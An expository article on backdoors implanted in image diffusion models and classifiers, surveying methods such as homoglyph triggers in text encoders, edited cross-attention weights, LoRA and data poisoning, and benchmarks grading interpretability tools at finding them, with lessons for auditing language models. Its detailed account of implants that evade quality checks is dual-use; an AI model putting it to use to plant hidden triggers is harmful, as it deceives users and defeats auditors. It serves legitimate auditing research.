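# Finding implanted associations in image diffusion models, and what it teaches about auditing language models

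## How text-to-image models work and what counts as finding an implanted association

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, from which the models learn to associate words with visual content. For example, they learn to associate "lantern" with a glass case and a flame, and "Monet" with a certain kind of brushwork. People can also deliberately add an association between a word and a picture of their choice by fine-tuning a model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples.

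An implanted association is a link that someone deliberately added to a model, so whoever added it knows its content. It connects a trigger, which is a character, word or sentence pattern in a prompt, to a target, which is the object, person, style or image that the model then produces. Security researchers usually call such a link a backdoor or a Trojan. In recent years, researchers have implanted links in image models and then checked whether interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside a network, could find them. "Find" can mean several things here, and understanding why requires some idea of how a prompt becomes a picture. We start with Stable Diffusion v1.4, a freely downloadable model from 2022, because many of the experiments used it.

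### One prompt through Stable Diffusion

The software first splits a prompt, such as "a lantern on a wooden table", into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023) puts Stable Diffusion's vocabulary at roughly 50,000 tokens, including some for famous people, emojis and the video game Fortnite.

A text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors, lists of numbers that the image generator can use. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. This encoder works from left to right, so the vector for "table" also depends on the earlier word "lantern". *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) notes that the marker that closes the prompt comes after every word and carries information about the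 whole prompt. A word can therefore influence the picture through the vectors of other tokens.

The picture itself starts as random noise. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, and its training consists of a guessing exercise: take a real image, add a random amount of noise, and adjust the network until it predicts the added noise well. With a caption y, the quantity that training pushes down is the average of

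‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise actually added, z_t is the noisy image at noise level t, τ(y) is the text encoder's output and ε_θ is the network's prediction. A network that predicts noise can also remove it. To generate a picture, the software begins with pure noise, subtracts a little of what the network predicts, and repeats this for some dozens of steps until an image remains.

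Running all those steps on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, moved the process into a compressed space. A separate network, the autoencoder, shrinks images to a small grid of numbers and can expand the grid back into an image. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, which is 48 times fewer numbers than in the original. All the denoising happens on this grid, and then the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the finished grid into a picture of a lantern on a table.

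The denoising network is called a U-Net after its shape, because it processes the grid at coarser and coarser resolutions and then works back up to the original one. It contains most of the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives about 860 million parameters for the U-Net and 123 million for the text encoder.

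Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different image each time. A single image is weak evidence of what a word does in a model, so researchers generate many images per prompt and count how often a feature appears. They can also change a word or two while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), an interactive guide for non-experts, shows a prompt for a cute bunny with and without a phrase about Pixar. The phrase makes the bunny more cartoonish but doesn't change its pose.

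### How the words reach the picture

The prompt influences the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) sit at grid resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8. Each layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q contains a query vector for each position in the image grid. K contains a key vector for each token of the prompt, and V contains a value vector for each token. The layer computes the queries from the current state of the image, and the keys and values from the text encoder's output, multiplying by a learned weight matrix in each case.

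The product QKᵀ scores each position's query against each token's key. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax then converts the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to one. For example, if the scaled scores at one position are 2 for "lantern", 0 for "wooden" and 0 for "table", and we ignore the other tokens, the weights are about 79%, 11% and 11%. The layer averages the three tokens' value vectors in those proportions, and the U-Net uses the result to update the image at that position.

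The weights form a table with a row for each image position and a column for each token. The "lantern" column, arranged as a grid, is the cross-attention map for "lantern", which shows how strongly each part of the image draws on that word. Each calculation produces one map per token because each token has one key, so a word that the software splits into two tokens gets two maps. Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel at every denoising step, which soon produces too many maps to examine individually. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) describes DAAM, a method that combines the maps across layers, parallel calculations and steps into a single heat map per word.

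The maps often look sensible. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) found that in Imagen, a Google model that also uses cross-attention, the pixels of a bear draw most on the word "bear". In a more informative experiment, they generated an image of a lemon cake, saved its maps, and imposed them while generating other cakes, taking the value vectors from the new prompts. The new cakes kept the lemon cake's layout, whereas reusing only the starting noise gave a completely different layout.

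Roughly, the attention maps determine where things appear in an image, and the value vectors determine what they are. The maps can also affect what appears. When Hertz and colleagues imposed the maps of a bicycle at every denoising step, a prompt for a car produced a bicycle. The division still poses a problem for auditors, because a map for "lantern" could in principle look ordinary while its value vector carries something other than a lantern. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly warns that the maps are useful for attribution but should not be treated as true outlines of objects.

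### Joint attention in newer models

Stable Diffusion v1.4 is small and old by the standards of late 2026. Leading image generators have moved from U-Nets to transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) presented the design of Stable Diffusion 3, which combines image patches and prompt tokens in one sequence and uses joint attention, so each element can draw on every other. The text vectors therefore change from layer to layer in response to the image, whereas the U-Net in Stable Diffusion v1.4 receives the same text vectors at every layer.

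FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, works in a similar way. Its early blocks keep separate weights for text and image, and each of 38 later blocks uses one set for both, according to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025). Word-by-word maps can still be made. *DCEdit* (2025) splits the joint attention table into four parts, one of which links image positions to prompt tokens much as cross-attention does. FLUX.1 also condenses the prompt into a single vector that adjusts the computation inside its blocks, as *SHIFT* (2026) explains. The word maps would not show this vector's influence on the image.

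The text encoders have grown too. FLUX.2 uses a Mistral 3 language model as its text encoder, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*. The image generator in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an October release with downloadable weights, has 5.6 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Stable Diffusion's U-Net. We can't assume that a finding about cross-attention in Stable Diffusion v1.4 holds for these models without testing it on them.

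### LoRA

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive and leaves the user with a second full-size model to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. Leave each original weight matrix W₀ untouched and learn only a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r (the rank) is very small. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, the correction takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Hu and colleagues tested the method on language models, and with GPT-3 they cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

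LoRA is now a routine way to customise image models, and Black Forest Labs advertised support for it from the first day of FLUX 3 Image Klein. Hobbyists use it to teach a model their own dog or a favourite drawing style, and share the small files. Because LoRA adds its correction BA to the original weights W₀, a user can merge the two and distribute only the sum, W. Nothing in the resulting file marks which part came later. An auditor can recover the correction by subtracting W₀ from W, but this requires the clean reference model, meaning the unaltered model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect one.

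### Implanted, learned and memorised

Ordinary training also produces associations that look much like implanted ones in a model's images. A model may draw a woman almost every time for the prompt "a nurse" because the training data often paired the two, without anyone having planned it. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measured such associations, mainly in Stable Diffusion 2.1, by generating many images per prompt, running an object detector over them and counting the detected objects. Prompts for a person jogging gave a woman in roughly 60% of images, prompts for a person running gave a man in about 80%, and nearly every image for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair.

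The wheelchair result shows that a strong association is not necessarily an implanted one. Researchers measure how well an implant works by its trigger success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that yield the target. The wheelchair link came from ordinary data, yet it is about as strong as an implant with a rate near 100%. An association is implanted only if somebody chose it. An auditor with a clean reference model can check whether a link existed before fine-tuning, but a link that appeared during fine-tuning may still be accidental. For example, a photographer who fine-tunes a model on pictures of lanterns, several of which happen to include birds, may link lanterns to birds without meaning to.

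The definition also covers associations implanted openly and without malice, as when a hobbyist trains a model to link a made-up word to photographs of a dog.

Memorisation, in which the model reproduces a particular training picture or something very close to it, is a separate matter. Chefer and colleagues cite earlier work that found this in fewer than 2% of Stable Diffusion's outputs, and they describe a milder, related effect. When they decomposed the model's representation of "a president" into simpler elements, one element was "Trump", and removing it left a man who resembled Obama. The model had blended well-known examples without copying any one photograph. Memorisation can overlap with implanted associations, since someone may choose a single fixed image as the target and so make the model memorise it on purpose. They still raise different concerns, and the survey *Trustworthy Text-to-Image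 Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) puts hidden triggers under security, bias under fairness and leaked training data under privacy.

### Five audit tasks

Suppose someone fine-tunes Stable Diffusion so that any prompt with the word "lantern" produces a kingfisher. "A lantern on a wooden table" now always gives a kingfisher on a wooden table, and the model otherwise behaves as before. An auditor might try any of five things with this model.

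| Task | Success on the lantern model |
|---|---|
| Flag an altered model | Report that this model contains an implanted link and that its clean original does not |
| Flag a triggering prompt | Pick out "a lantern on a wooden table" and pass "a candle on a wooden table" |
| Name the trigger and target | Answer "lantern" and "kingfisher" |
| Locate the link in the weights | Point to the layers, neurons or weights that carry it |
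| Remove the link | Get lanterns back, with kingfishers still available to anyone who asks for one |

An auditor can succeed at almost any one of these tasks without making progress on the others.

An auditor who has the clean reference model can easily detect a change by comparing the weights. But a LoRA that adds a watercolour style also changes the weights, so a difference doesn't show that there is a hidden link. The auditor also can't read the trigger from the weights, because the correction BA is a matrix of numbers and doesn't contain the word "lantern".

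A detector that scores whole prompts may flag "a lantern on a wooden table" without indicating which of the six words raised the score. The auditor can delete the words one at a time and see when the score drops. This should work for a one-word trigger but will give unclear results if the trigger is a sentence pattern made up of several words. Looking at the output helps identify the target, though a single picture of a kingfisher doesn't show whether the target is that species, birds in general or the colour blue. Both methods also assume that the auditor already has a triggering prompt. Searching for one by trying each of 50,000 tokens alone is feasible, but trying every ordered pair would take 2.5 billion prompts.

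Naming the link, on the other hand, may take no special tools. A user who types "lantern", gets a kingfisher and tries a few variations can work out both trigger and target with black-box access, meaning from inputs and outputs alone, but does not learn where in the model the link is stored. Localization, the search for the layers, neurons or weights that carry a concept or association, requires white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity. It tends to be far easier for a researcher who already knows the trigger, because they can compare the model's internal activity on prompts with and without "lantern". Good results from that comparison would not show that the same tool could have discovered the trigger.

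Removal is independent of the rest. Replacing the suspect model with the clean one removes the link, even if nobody ever learned what it was. An auditor who knows the exact trigger and target may still fail to remove it. Training the model never to draw kingfishers would stop the unwanted birds but also spoil every legitimate request for one, and a filter that rejects prompts containing "lantern" leaves the model unchanged.

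For these reasons, to interpret a claim that a tool "detected" an implanted association, a reader needs to know which task the tool performed and what the investigators started with, such as the clean reference model, a list of candidate triggers, or the trigger itself.

### Why researchers implant links

Natural associations are poor material for testing interpretability tools because nobody has a full list of them. Chefer and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's image of "a painter" relied on Monet, whom the prompt didn't mention. They checked this by removing the Monet element, and the painting disappeared from the picture. No comparable check exists for associations their tool failed to report.

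When researchers implant an association, they know what a tool should find, so they can count its misses. If they linked "lantern" and "kingfisher", a tool that returns "wooden", or returns nothing, has failed. The test must also include clean models and ordinary prompts, because otherwise a tool that flags everything would get a perfect score. Researchers have tested tools this way on image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures, and on language models with hidden objectives, which are goals that a model pursues across many situations and does not reveal when asked. It is less certain how well the scores carry over to natural associations, because a link added in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier or harder to find than one that built up over a model's original training.

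## Trojans implanted in image classifiers to grade interpretability tools

Testing interpretability tools on deliberately altered models began as a game among researchers at OpenAI. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), his account of the thinking of Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability team. One researcher alters a neural network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the altered network and must use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong. The team wanted tools that catch problems without anyone having to "get lucky".

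In 2021 Hubinger turned this auditing game into a research proposal for language models. An attacker alters a model so that it breaks a stated specification, an auditor describes what is wrong with it, and a judge who knows the alteration scores the description. An incomplete description earns partial credit. For example, if the attacker trained the model on media from one side of politics, an auditor who reports only that it talks about politics too much gets a fairly low score. Hubinger would let the auditor run the model on any input but withhold the training data and the clean reference model.

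Every model in the game also has flaws that nobody implanted, so an auditor may report one of those and lose. One of Hubinger's remedies was to have the attacker make bigger changes. This makes the scoring fairer, but it also makes the implanted flaw easier to find than many natural ones would be.

Paul Colognese extended the game in 2022 to more abstract properties, such as whether a model performs optimization, that is, searches internally for actions that serve some objective. In one example, the attacker trains one model to play chess well and another to make random legal moves, and the auditor must use an interpretability tool to show that only the first one optimizes. The basic difficulty Colognese saw is that nobody can be sure whether a model has an internal property without using the tools under test. A model that plays good chess is probably optimizing somehow, but a model that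 moves at random might be too, and its moves alone wouldn't reveal it.

Implanted associations largely avoid this difficulty because they are facts about behaviour. To confirm that a classifier labels pictures with forks as cicadas, a researcher only has to show it pictures with forks. However, such a test measures whether tools help people find a behaviour, which is a more modest achievement than establishing how a network works inside.

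### Twelve trojans in one classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They fine-tuned ResNet50, a widely used network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, to implant 12 associations, which they call trojans. In a classifier, the trigger is something in the picture and the target is a wrong label.

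| Type of trojan | Trigger | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small image pasted onto the picture | Smiley emoji → bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole picture | Piggy bank in jellybean texture → ruler | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An everyday object that happens to be in the photo | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any picture, and the other half only on pictures of one class. For example, a green star made the network label wallets as orangutans but was meant to have no effect on pictures of other classes. Implanting the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

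The natural-feature trojans most resemble the flaws that networks learn on their own. Stephen Casper, the lead researcher, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) that a network trained on clean ImageNet data will link forks to food and tennis balls to dogs in much the same way. The natural-feature trojans were also the weakest implants, partly because the researchers used an imperfect object detector to find photos containing the trigger.

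### Saliency tools

A saliency tool, also called a feature attribution tool, takes one picture and marks the parts that most influenced the network's answer. Some tools calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score for a label. Others alter parts of the picture and measure the effect on the score. Occlusion, one of the simplest, covers one region at a time and records how far the score drops.

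Casper and colleagues tested 16 such tools under generous conditions. Every picture already contained a patch trigger, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered, and they measured how well each tool's map correlated with the true location of the patch. They compared the tools with an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using the network. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently, on both ResNet50 and an older network called VGG19. Five other tools did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Occlusion has known weaknesses, since it tends to miss very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

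Even a perfect saliency tool can only mark what is in the picture it receives, so if an auditor's collection contains no green stars, no map will highlight one. If the collection does contain a wallet with a green star on it, the auditor can run the network and see the answer "orangutan". The map may help explain the error, but the auditor has already found it. As Casper told AXRP, anyone who can debug with these tools already has data that shows the bug. The same limitation applies to the cross-attention maps of image generators, which cover only the words of a prompt that somebody has already typed.

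Casper did see uses for saliency tools elsewhere, for example in court, where the question may be why a system made a particular decision about one person.

### Feature synthesis tools

Feature synthesis tools need no picture of the trigger. They construct an input that pushes the network towards a chosen label, in the hope that the trigger will show up in it. In outline, the tool looks for the picture x that maximises

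s_t(x) − λR(x)

where s_t(x) is the network's score for the label t, R(x) is a penalty for pictures that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The tool starts from something like random noise, works out which small changes to the pixels would raise the total, makes them, and repeats.

Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, pointed out a reason to expect these tools to fail. A network usually calls something a dog because it is a dog, so a tool that searches for dog-like inputs should mostly produce dogs rather than some rare trigger that also yields the label.

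Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. Four of the existing methods were versions of feature visualization, which generates a whole picture that strongly activates one neuron, either the target label's output neuron or one deeper in the network. Adversarial patches and a method called TABOR look for a small addition that changes the label the network gives to many different pictures. Robust feature-level adversaries do this too, but they make the patch by adjusting the internal activity of an image generator, so the patch tends to resemble a real object. One of the new methods fine-tunes the whole generator and can produce many patches quickly. The other, SNAFUE, starts from synthetic patches and searches about 265,000 natural image patches for ones that the network represents similarly.

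The researchers scored the methods by showing the resulting pictures to 1,000 people, in groups of 100, and asking them to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Tool | Correct answers, average over 12 trojans |
|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 47% |
| The same with a fine-tuned generator | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 39% |
| Feature visualization, best version | 37% |
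| Adversarial patches | 30% |
| TABOR | 18% |
| Feature visualization, two worst versions | 12% |
| Pictures from all nine tools together | 49% |

The two worst versions of feature visualization did no better than guessing. Looking at neurons deep inside the network also helped people less than looking at the output neuron for the target label, probably because a trigger activates a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron also responds to irrelevant things.

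Accuracy varied widely around the 49% average. When shown pictures from all nine tools, people were right about 81% of the time for natural-feature trojans, 58% for patches and less than 8% for styles, which is worse than chance. A few individual tools did better on particular styles, such as TABOR with 45% for jellybeans, but none worked across all four styles. The jellybeans result may not reflect the trojan, since a blur of bright colours could remind people of jellybeans whichever network it came from.

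Individual scores also depended heavily on the people looking. For the fork trojan, 98 of 100 people chose correctly with the original robust feature-level adversaries, but only one of 100 did with the fine-tuned generator. Casper said on AXRP that the generator's pictures showed something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and that people had answered "bowl". He thought that someone used to such pictures would have noticed that the stripes resembled the tines of a fork. The people surveyed had received no explanation of how the tools worked, so Casper thought the scores were probably a lower bound. That seems right for experts answering the same questions, but a real auditor would have to think of "fork" without a list of eight options, which is much harder.

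### The 2024 competition

In *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023), the researchers then offered $4,000 for a new method that beat the 49% record. They also offered $1,000 for each of four secret natural-feature trojans in the same network, which entrants could find "by any means necessary". *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the fine-tuned generator. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks a method called FEUD second.

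The secret trojans are closer to the original auditing game because entrants had to name the trigger without a list of options. But they knew each trojan's target label and that its trigger was an everyday object.

| Tool | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
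| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The headings give each target label with the true trigger in brackets. The judges accepted "flowerpot" and "wooden spoon" as correct, so two entries found all four triggers. The links were not strong. A chair produced the label "coho salmon" only 17.6% of the time, but four of the five entrants still identified the chair as the trigger.

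Some of the wrong answers fit Filan's worry. Boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so the SNAFUE entry had probably picked up ordinary features of the target class. Prototype Generation, which draws a varied set of pictures for a label, had the same problem during development. When it simply maximised the score for a label, strong natural features tended to crowd out the trojan, so its objective had to be changed.

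The two entries with full marks both compared the altered network with an unaltered one. *TextCAVs* shows most clearly how this helps. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) developed the method partly for chest X-rays, where labelled example pictures of each concept are expensive. It uses CLIP to turn a word such as "carrot" into a vector, then translates that vector into the classifier's internal activity. It then calculates how much a small step in the carrot direction would raise the score for "drum". For the competition, Angus Nicolson ran a long list of words through both networks and kept those that affected the altered one much more. Carrots should not affect the drum score in a normal classifier, so "carrot" stands out.

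The competition's rules allowed this, but Hubinger's version of the game would have ruled out using the original model. Someone looking for a natural flaw usually has no clean version of the network for comparison. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence that an auditor can name a trigger when given the target and a clean network, but weaker evidence of how the same tools would perform without that help.

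The tools still failed mainly on style triggers. Moore and Shriver, who built FEUD, published the captions it generated for each trojan. The captions for the green star and the fork mention those objects, but the caption for elephant skin describes a plate of food with bananas, and the one for wood grain describes birds on a branch. Casper and colleagues conclude in their competition report that people can now rediscover all the patch and natural-feature trojans with one method or another. They leave open whether style triggers need better tools or are too hard for people to recognise in a generated picture.

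Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to language models. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues), for example, grades tools on more than 720 models with known decision rules.

### Whether trojans are too easy

Implanted trojans may be easier to find than the flaws that matter in practice. Someone chose each trigger to be distinctive and trained the network until it learned the link, whereas a natural flaw may be faint and hard to describe, or may depend on several things at once. Casper and colleagues accept much of this. They write that finding trojans "may be a much easier challenge than real-world debugging", and they warn against reading too much into 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey. In both the competition's announcement and its report, they defend the benchmark as a "basic sanity check".

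Failing a sanity check is stronger evidence about a tool than passing one. If a tool can't help people find a smiley face that flips the label more than nine times in ten, there is little reason to trust it with something subtler, while success only justifies a harder test. If the trojan test is treated as a sanity check, the objection doesn't weaken the bad results, such as those of most saliency tools, but it does limit what anyone should conclude from the good ones.

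In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether visualization methods produce different pictures for abnormally trained networks and normal ones. The methods could detect starkly abnormal networks but struggled with subtle abnormalities, and they often failed to identify the inputs that caused the odd behaviour.

However, the strength of the link doesn't seem to be the only thing that affects how easily a trojan is found. In the benchmark, people did best on the natural-feature trojans, which had the lowest success rates, and worst on styles, most of which worked nearly every time. The trojans differed in more than strength, since a fork is also easier to draw and name than a texture. Still, the results suggest that a weak link to a recognisable object may be easier to find than a strong link to something diffuse. Prototype Generation found that trojans can even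 be harder than natural features for a tool that draws the most typical example of a class.

The auditors' advance knowledge probably mattered more. Every synthesis tool in the benchmark started from the target label, one of 1,000, and everyone knew the network had been altered. An auditor checking an unfamiliar classifier would have to repeat the search for each label and then decide which of the strange pictures, if any, pointed to a real flaw.

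## Trigger words implanted in Stable Diffusion

In a text-to-image model, the trigger is in the prompt and the target is in the picture, so researchers have more triggers and targets to choose from than they do with a classifier. They can also implant the association in different parts of the model, and its location affects which traces an auditor could find.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, showed that changing only the text encoder is enough to implant a trigger in Stable Diffusion. The paper is named after a prank in which people click on a link and unexpectedly get a Rick Astley music video.

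### A look-alike letter in the text encoder

The researchers altered the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and left the U-Net and autoencoder unchanged. Their usual trigger was a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different character code, such as the Cyrillic о in place of the Latin o. Someone reading "a boat on a lake" wouldn't notice that one letter is Cyrillic. A user could also introduce the trigger unknowingly by copying a prompt from a website.

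The U-Net receives the prompt only as vectors from the text encoder. When the prompt contains the trigger, the altered encoder produces roughly the vectors that the clean encoder would produce for a different prompt, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". The unaltered U-Net turns those vectors into a picture as usual, so the picture no longer contains the boat.

Some targets replaced the whole prompt like this, while others added a single attribute and left the rest of the picture much as it was. With an attribute target, a prompt for a man sitting at a table still gives a man at a table, but he may wear a hat, or the picture may turn into a watercolour. The researchers also used emojis, ordinary words and names as triggers. In one demonstration, politicians' names produced pictures of other people.

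Struppek and colleagues did not report a trigger success rate because they considered the effect too qualitative for a simple count. Instead, they relied mainly on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The table gives averages over five altered encoders, each with one whole-prompt target.

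| Measure | Clean encoder | Altered encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of triggered prompts to the target prompt | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Similarity to the clean encoder on ordinary prompts | 1 | 0.98 |
| Image quality on ordinary prompts (FID, lower is better) | 17.05 | 17.54 |
| Accuracy in labelling ImageNet photos | 69.8% | 69.2% |

The first row shows that the trigger moved the text vectors most of the way to the target. The other rows cover ordinary use. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real photographs, and the researchers calculated it from 10,000 ordinary captions. For the last row, they paired the text encoder with CLIP's own image encoder and tested how well the two labeled photographs. Both measures hardly changed, but they are averages over many inputs, so a change that affected only a few words would probably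 not show up in them.

The researchers also used CLIP to score how well each picture matched the target prompt. Pictures from triggered prompts scored about 31 out of 100, roughly the same as pictures a clean model made from the target prompts. With a control encoder that had no link, the score was about 16.

Later studies measured how often such triggers work. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) implanted two such links in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and measured a 100% success rate for both. In *EvilEdit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured 98.4% in a test with one simple prompt template. Triggers are less reliable in harder cases. Struppek and colleagues found that parts of the original prompt sometimes still affected the image, especially when the trigger was in a keyword added to the prompt, and that some attributes would not attach to celebrities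 with a very distinctive appearance.

One encoder could hold 32 implanted associations at once, each with its own trigger character. The associations still worked, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly.

Such a link should leave a trace in the text vectors. The original CLIP encoder is public, so an auditor can run the same prompts through it and the suspect encoder, then compare the vectors without generating any images. The two encoders should give nearly identical vectors for ordinary prompts and very different ones for prompts containing the trigger. The test prompts have to include the trigger, though, which is feasible for single characters but much less so for phrases.

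### Links in the cross-attention weights

Wang and colleagues put the link one step later, in the matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values for cross-attention. These matrices make up 2.2% of the U-Net's weights. The researchers worked mainly with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a close relative of v1.4, and calculated the new weights directly instead of training the model.

In the main test, "beautiful cat" produced a zebra in all 1,000 images. These images all came from one prompt, "a photo of a beautiful cat", but the paper also shows successful examples with longer prompts. The words "beautiful" and "cat" still had their normal effects when used separately. In another example, "stop sign" produced speed limit signs, which could cause trouble if someone used the images to train a system that recognises road signs.

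The text vectors are the same as in the clean model, so comparing text encoders would not reveal the implanted association. The implant changes what the U-Net computes from those vectors. When the researchers linked "cat" to "gun" and plotted the value vectors, those for "cat" fell among those for "gun". The cross-attention map for "cat" might still look normal, so an auditor would want to examine the value vectors too, preferably alongside those of a clean reference model.

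### Links in a LoRA or the whole U-Net

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) used a LoRA to make Stable Diffusion v1.4 produce one fixed picture, for example of a cat, whenever a caption contained a trigger. It left the text encoder unchanged. The triggers were words or symbols added to the caption, such as the made-up word "mignneko".

They tried ten triggers and found that success depended on how much the trigger changed the text vectors. The word "anonymous" worked with captions of celebrity faces but worked badly with captions of Pokémon, where adding it barely changed the vectors. The model then couldn't distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones and tended to produce the target for both. A weak trigger like this would be easy to notice, because the cat would keep appearing in images generated without the trigger.

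A fixed target also gives an auditor good reason to be suspicious, because the pictures show nearly the same cat every time. The weights are less informative, because a harmless LoRA changes them too.

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, fine-tuned the whole U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their main trigger was an invisible character, which takes up no space on the screen but still reaches the text encoder. They tried three kinds of target:

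| Target | Example | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A patch in the top left corner | A smiling face drawn with lines | 88.5–98.8% |
| One object in place of another | A cat instead of a dog | 65.8–73.0% |
| A style | A black and white photo | 60.1–75.7% |

The patch was the easiest to implant, perhaps because its pixels are the same in every image, whereas a cat has to fit into a new scene each time.

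The trigger's cross-attention map depended on the target. For the patch, it was concentrated on that corner of the image. For the cat, it was concentrated on features that distinguish cats from dogs, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. For the style, it covered the whole image. An invisible character shouldn't normally contribute anything in particular to an image, so a map like the first two would be a useful clue. A map covering the whole image would be harder to interpret.

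The link also applied to words that weren't used to create it. After Zhai and colleagues trained the model to replace dogs with cats, entering "puppy" with the trigger produced a kitten. An auditor who reported only that the trigger makes the word "dog" produce a cat would have described the link too narrowly.

The researchers also tested whether further fine-tuning could remove the link. Training on ordinary captions and pictures left it largely intact. The link quickly disappeared when they put the trigger back in its original position in some of the captions and paired those captions with ordinary pictures. Removal was therefore easy for someone who already knew the trigger and its position in the prompt.

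### Links that come from training pictures

Hobbyists use personalisation methods to teach a model a new subject from a few photographs, and the same methods can implant associations. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) found that new tokens worked much better as triggers than existing ones.

Existing words can also be triggers. Chew and colleagues used a personalisation method called Textual Inversion to link "beautiful car" to pictures of a chow chow, a breed of dog, with a success rate of 100%. This moved the text vector for "beautiful car" away from those for similar phrases, such as "beautiful automobile", and close to the one for "chow chow". An auditor could look for phrases that have moved away from their synonyms, which might not require a clean reference model.

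Nightshade is a tool that requires no access to the model. Researchers at the University of Chicago built it for artists who object to the use of their work in AI training. It makes small changes to pictures, and a model that later trains on enough of them learns the wrong content for an ordinary word, such as cats for "dog". Related words like "puppy" tend to be affected too. Users would soon run into the problem because the trigger is a common word. But if the altered pictures were part of the model's original training data, there may be no clean reference model to compare it with.

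### Comparing the locations

Wang and colleagues ran their own method and three earlier ones through the same test, again with a zebra as the target.

| Component changed | Weights changed | Trigger success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0 | 0% | 16.16 |
| Text encoder (Struppek and colleagues) | 123 million | 98.4% | 17.11 |
| Cross-attention matrices (Wang and colleagues) | 19 million | 100% | 16.29 |
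| Whole U-Net (Zhai and colleagues) | 860 million | 47.5% | 16.52 |
| Whole U-Net, from a few pictures (Huang and colleagues) | 860 million | 69.8% | 21.06 |

The ranking deserves some caution because the researchers compared rival methods with their own. The 47.5% is also well below the 65.8–73.0% that Zhai and colleagues reported for object targets, though they used other pairs of objects, such as dogs and cats.

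The FID column matters more for auditing. Three of the four altered models score within one point of the clean model, even where the researchers fine-tuned the entire U-Net. Someone who checked a downloaded model only for picture quality would probably accept all three. The number of changed weights doesn't help much either, since the strongest association in the table involved changing the fewest weights.

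### How realistic the implants are

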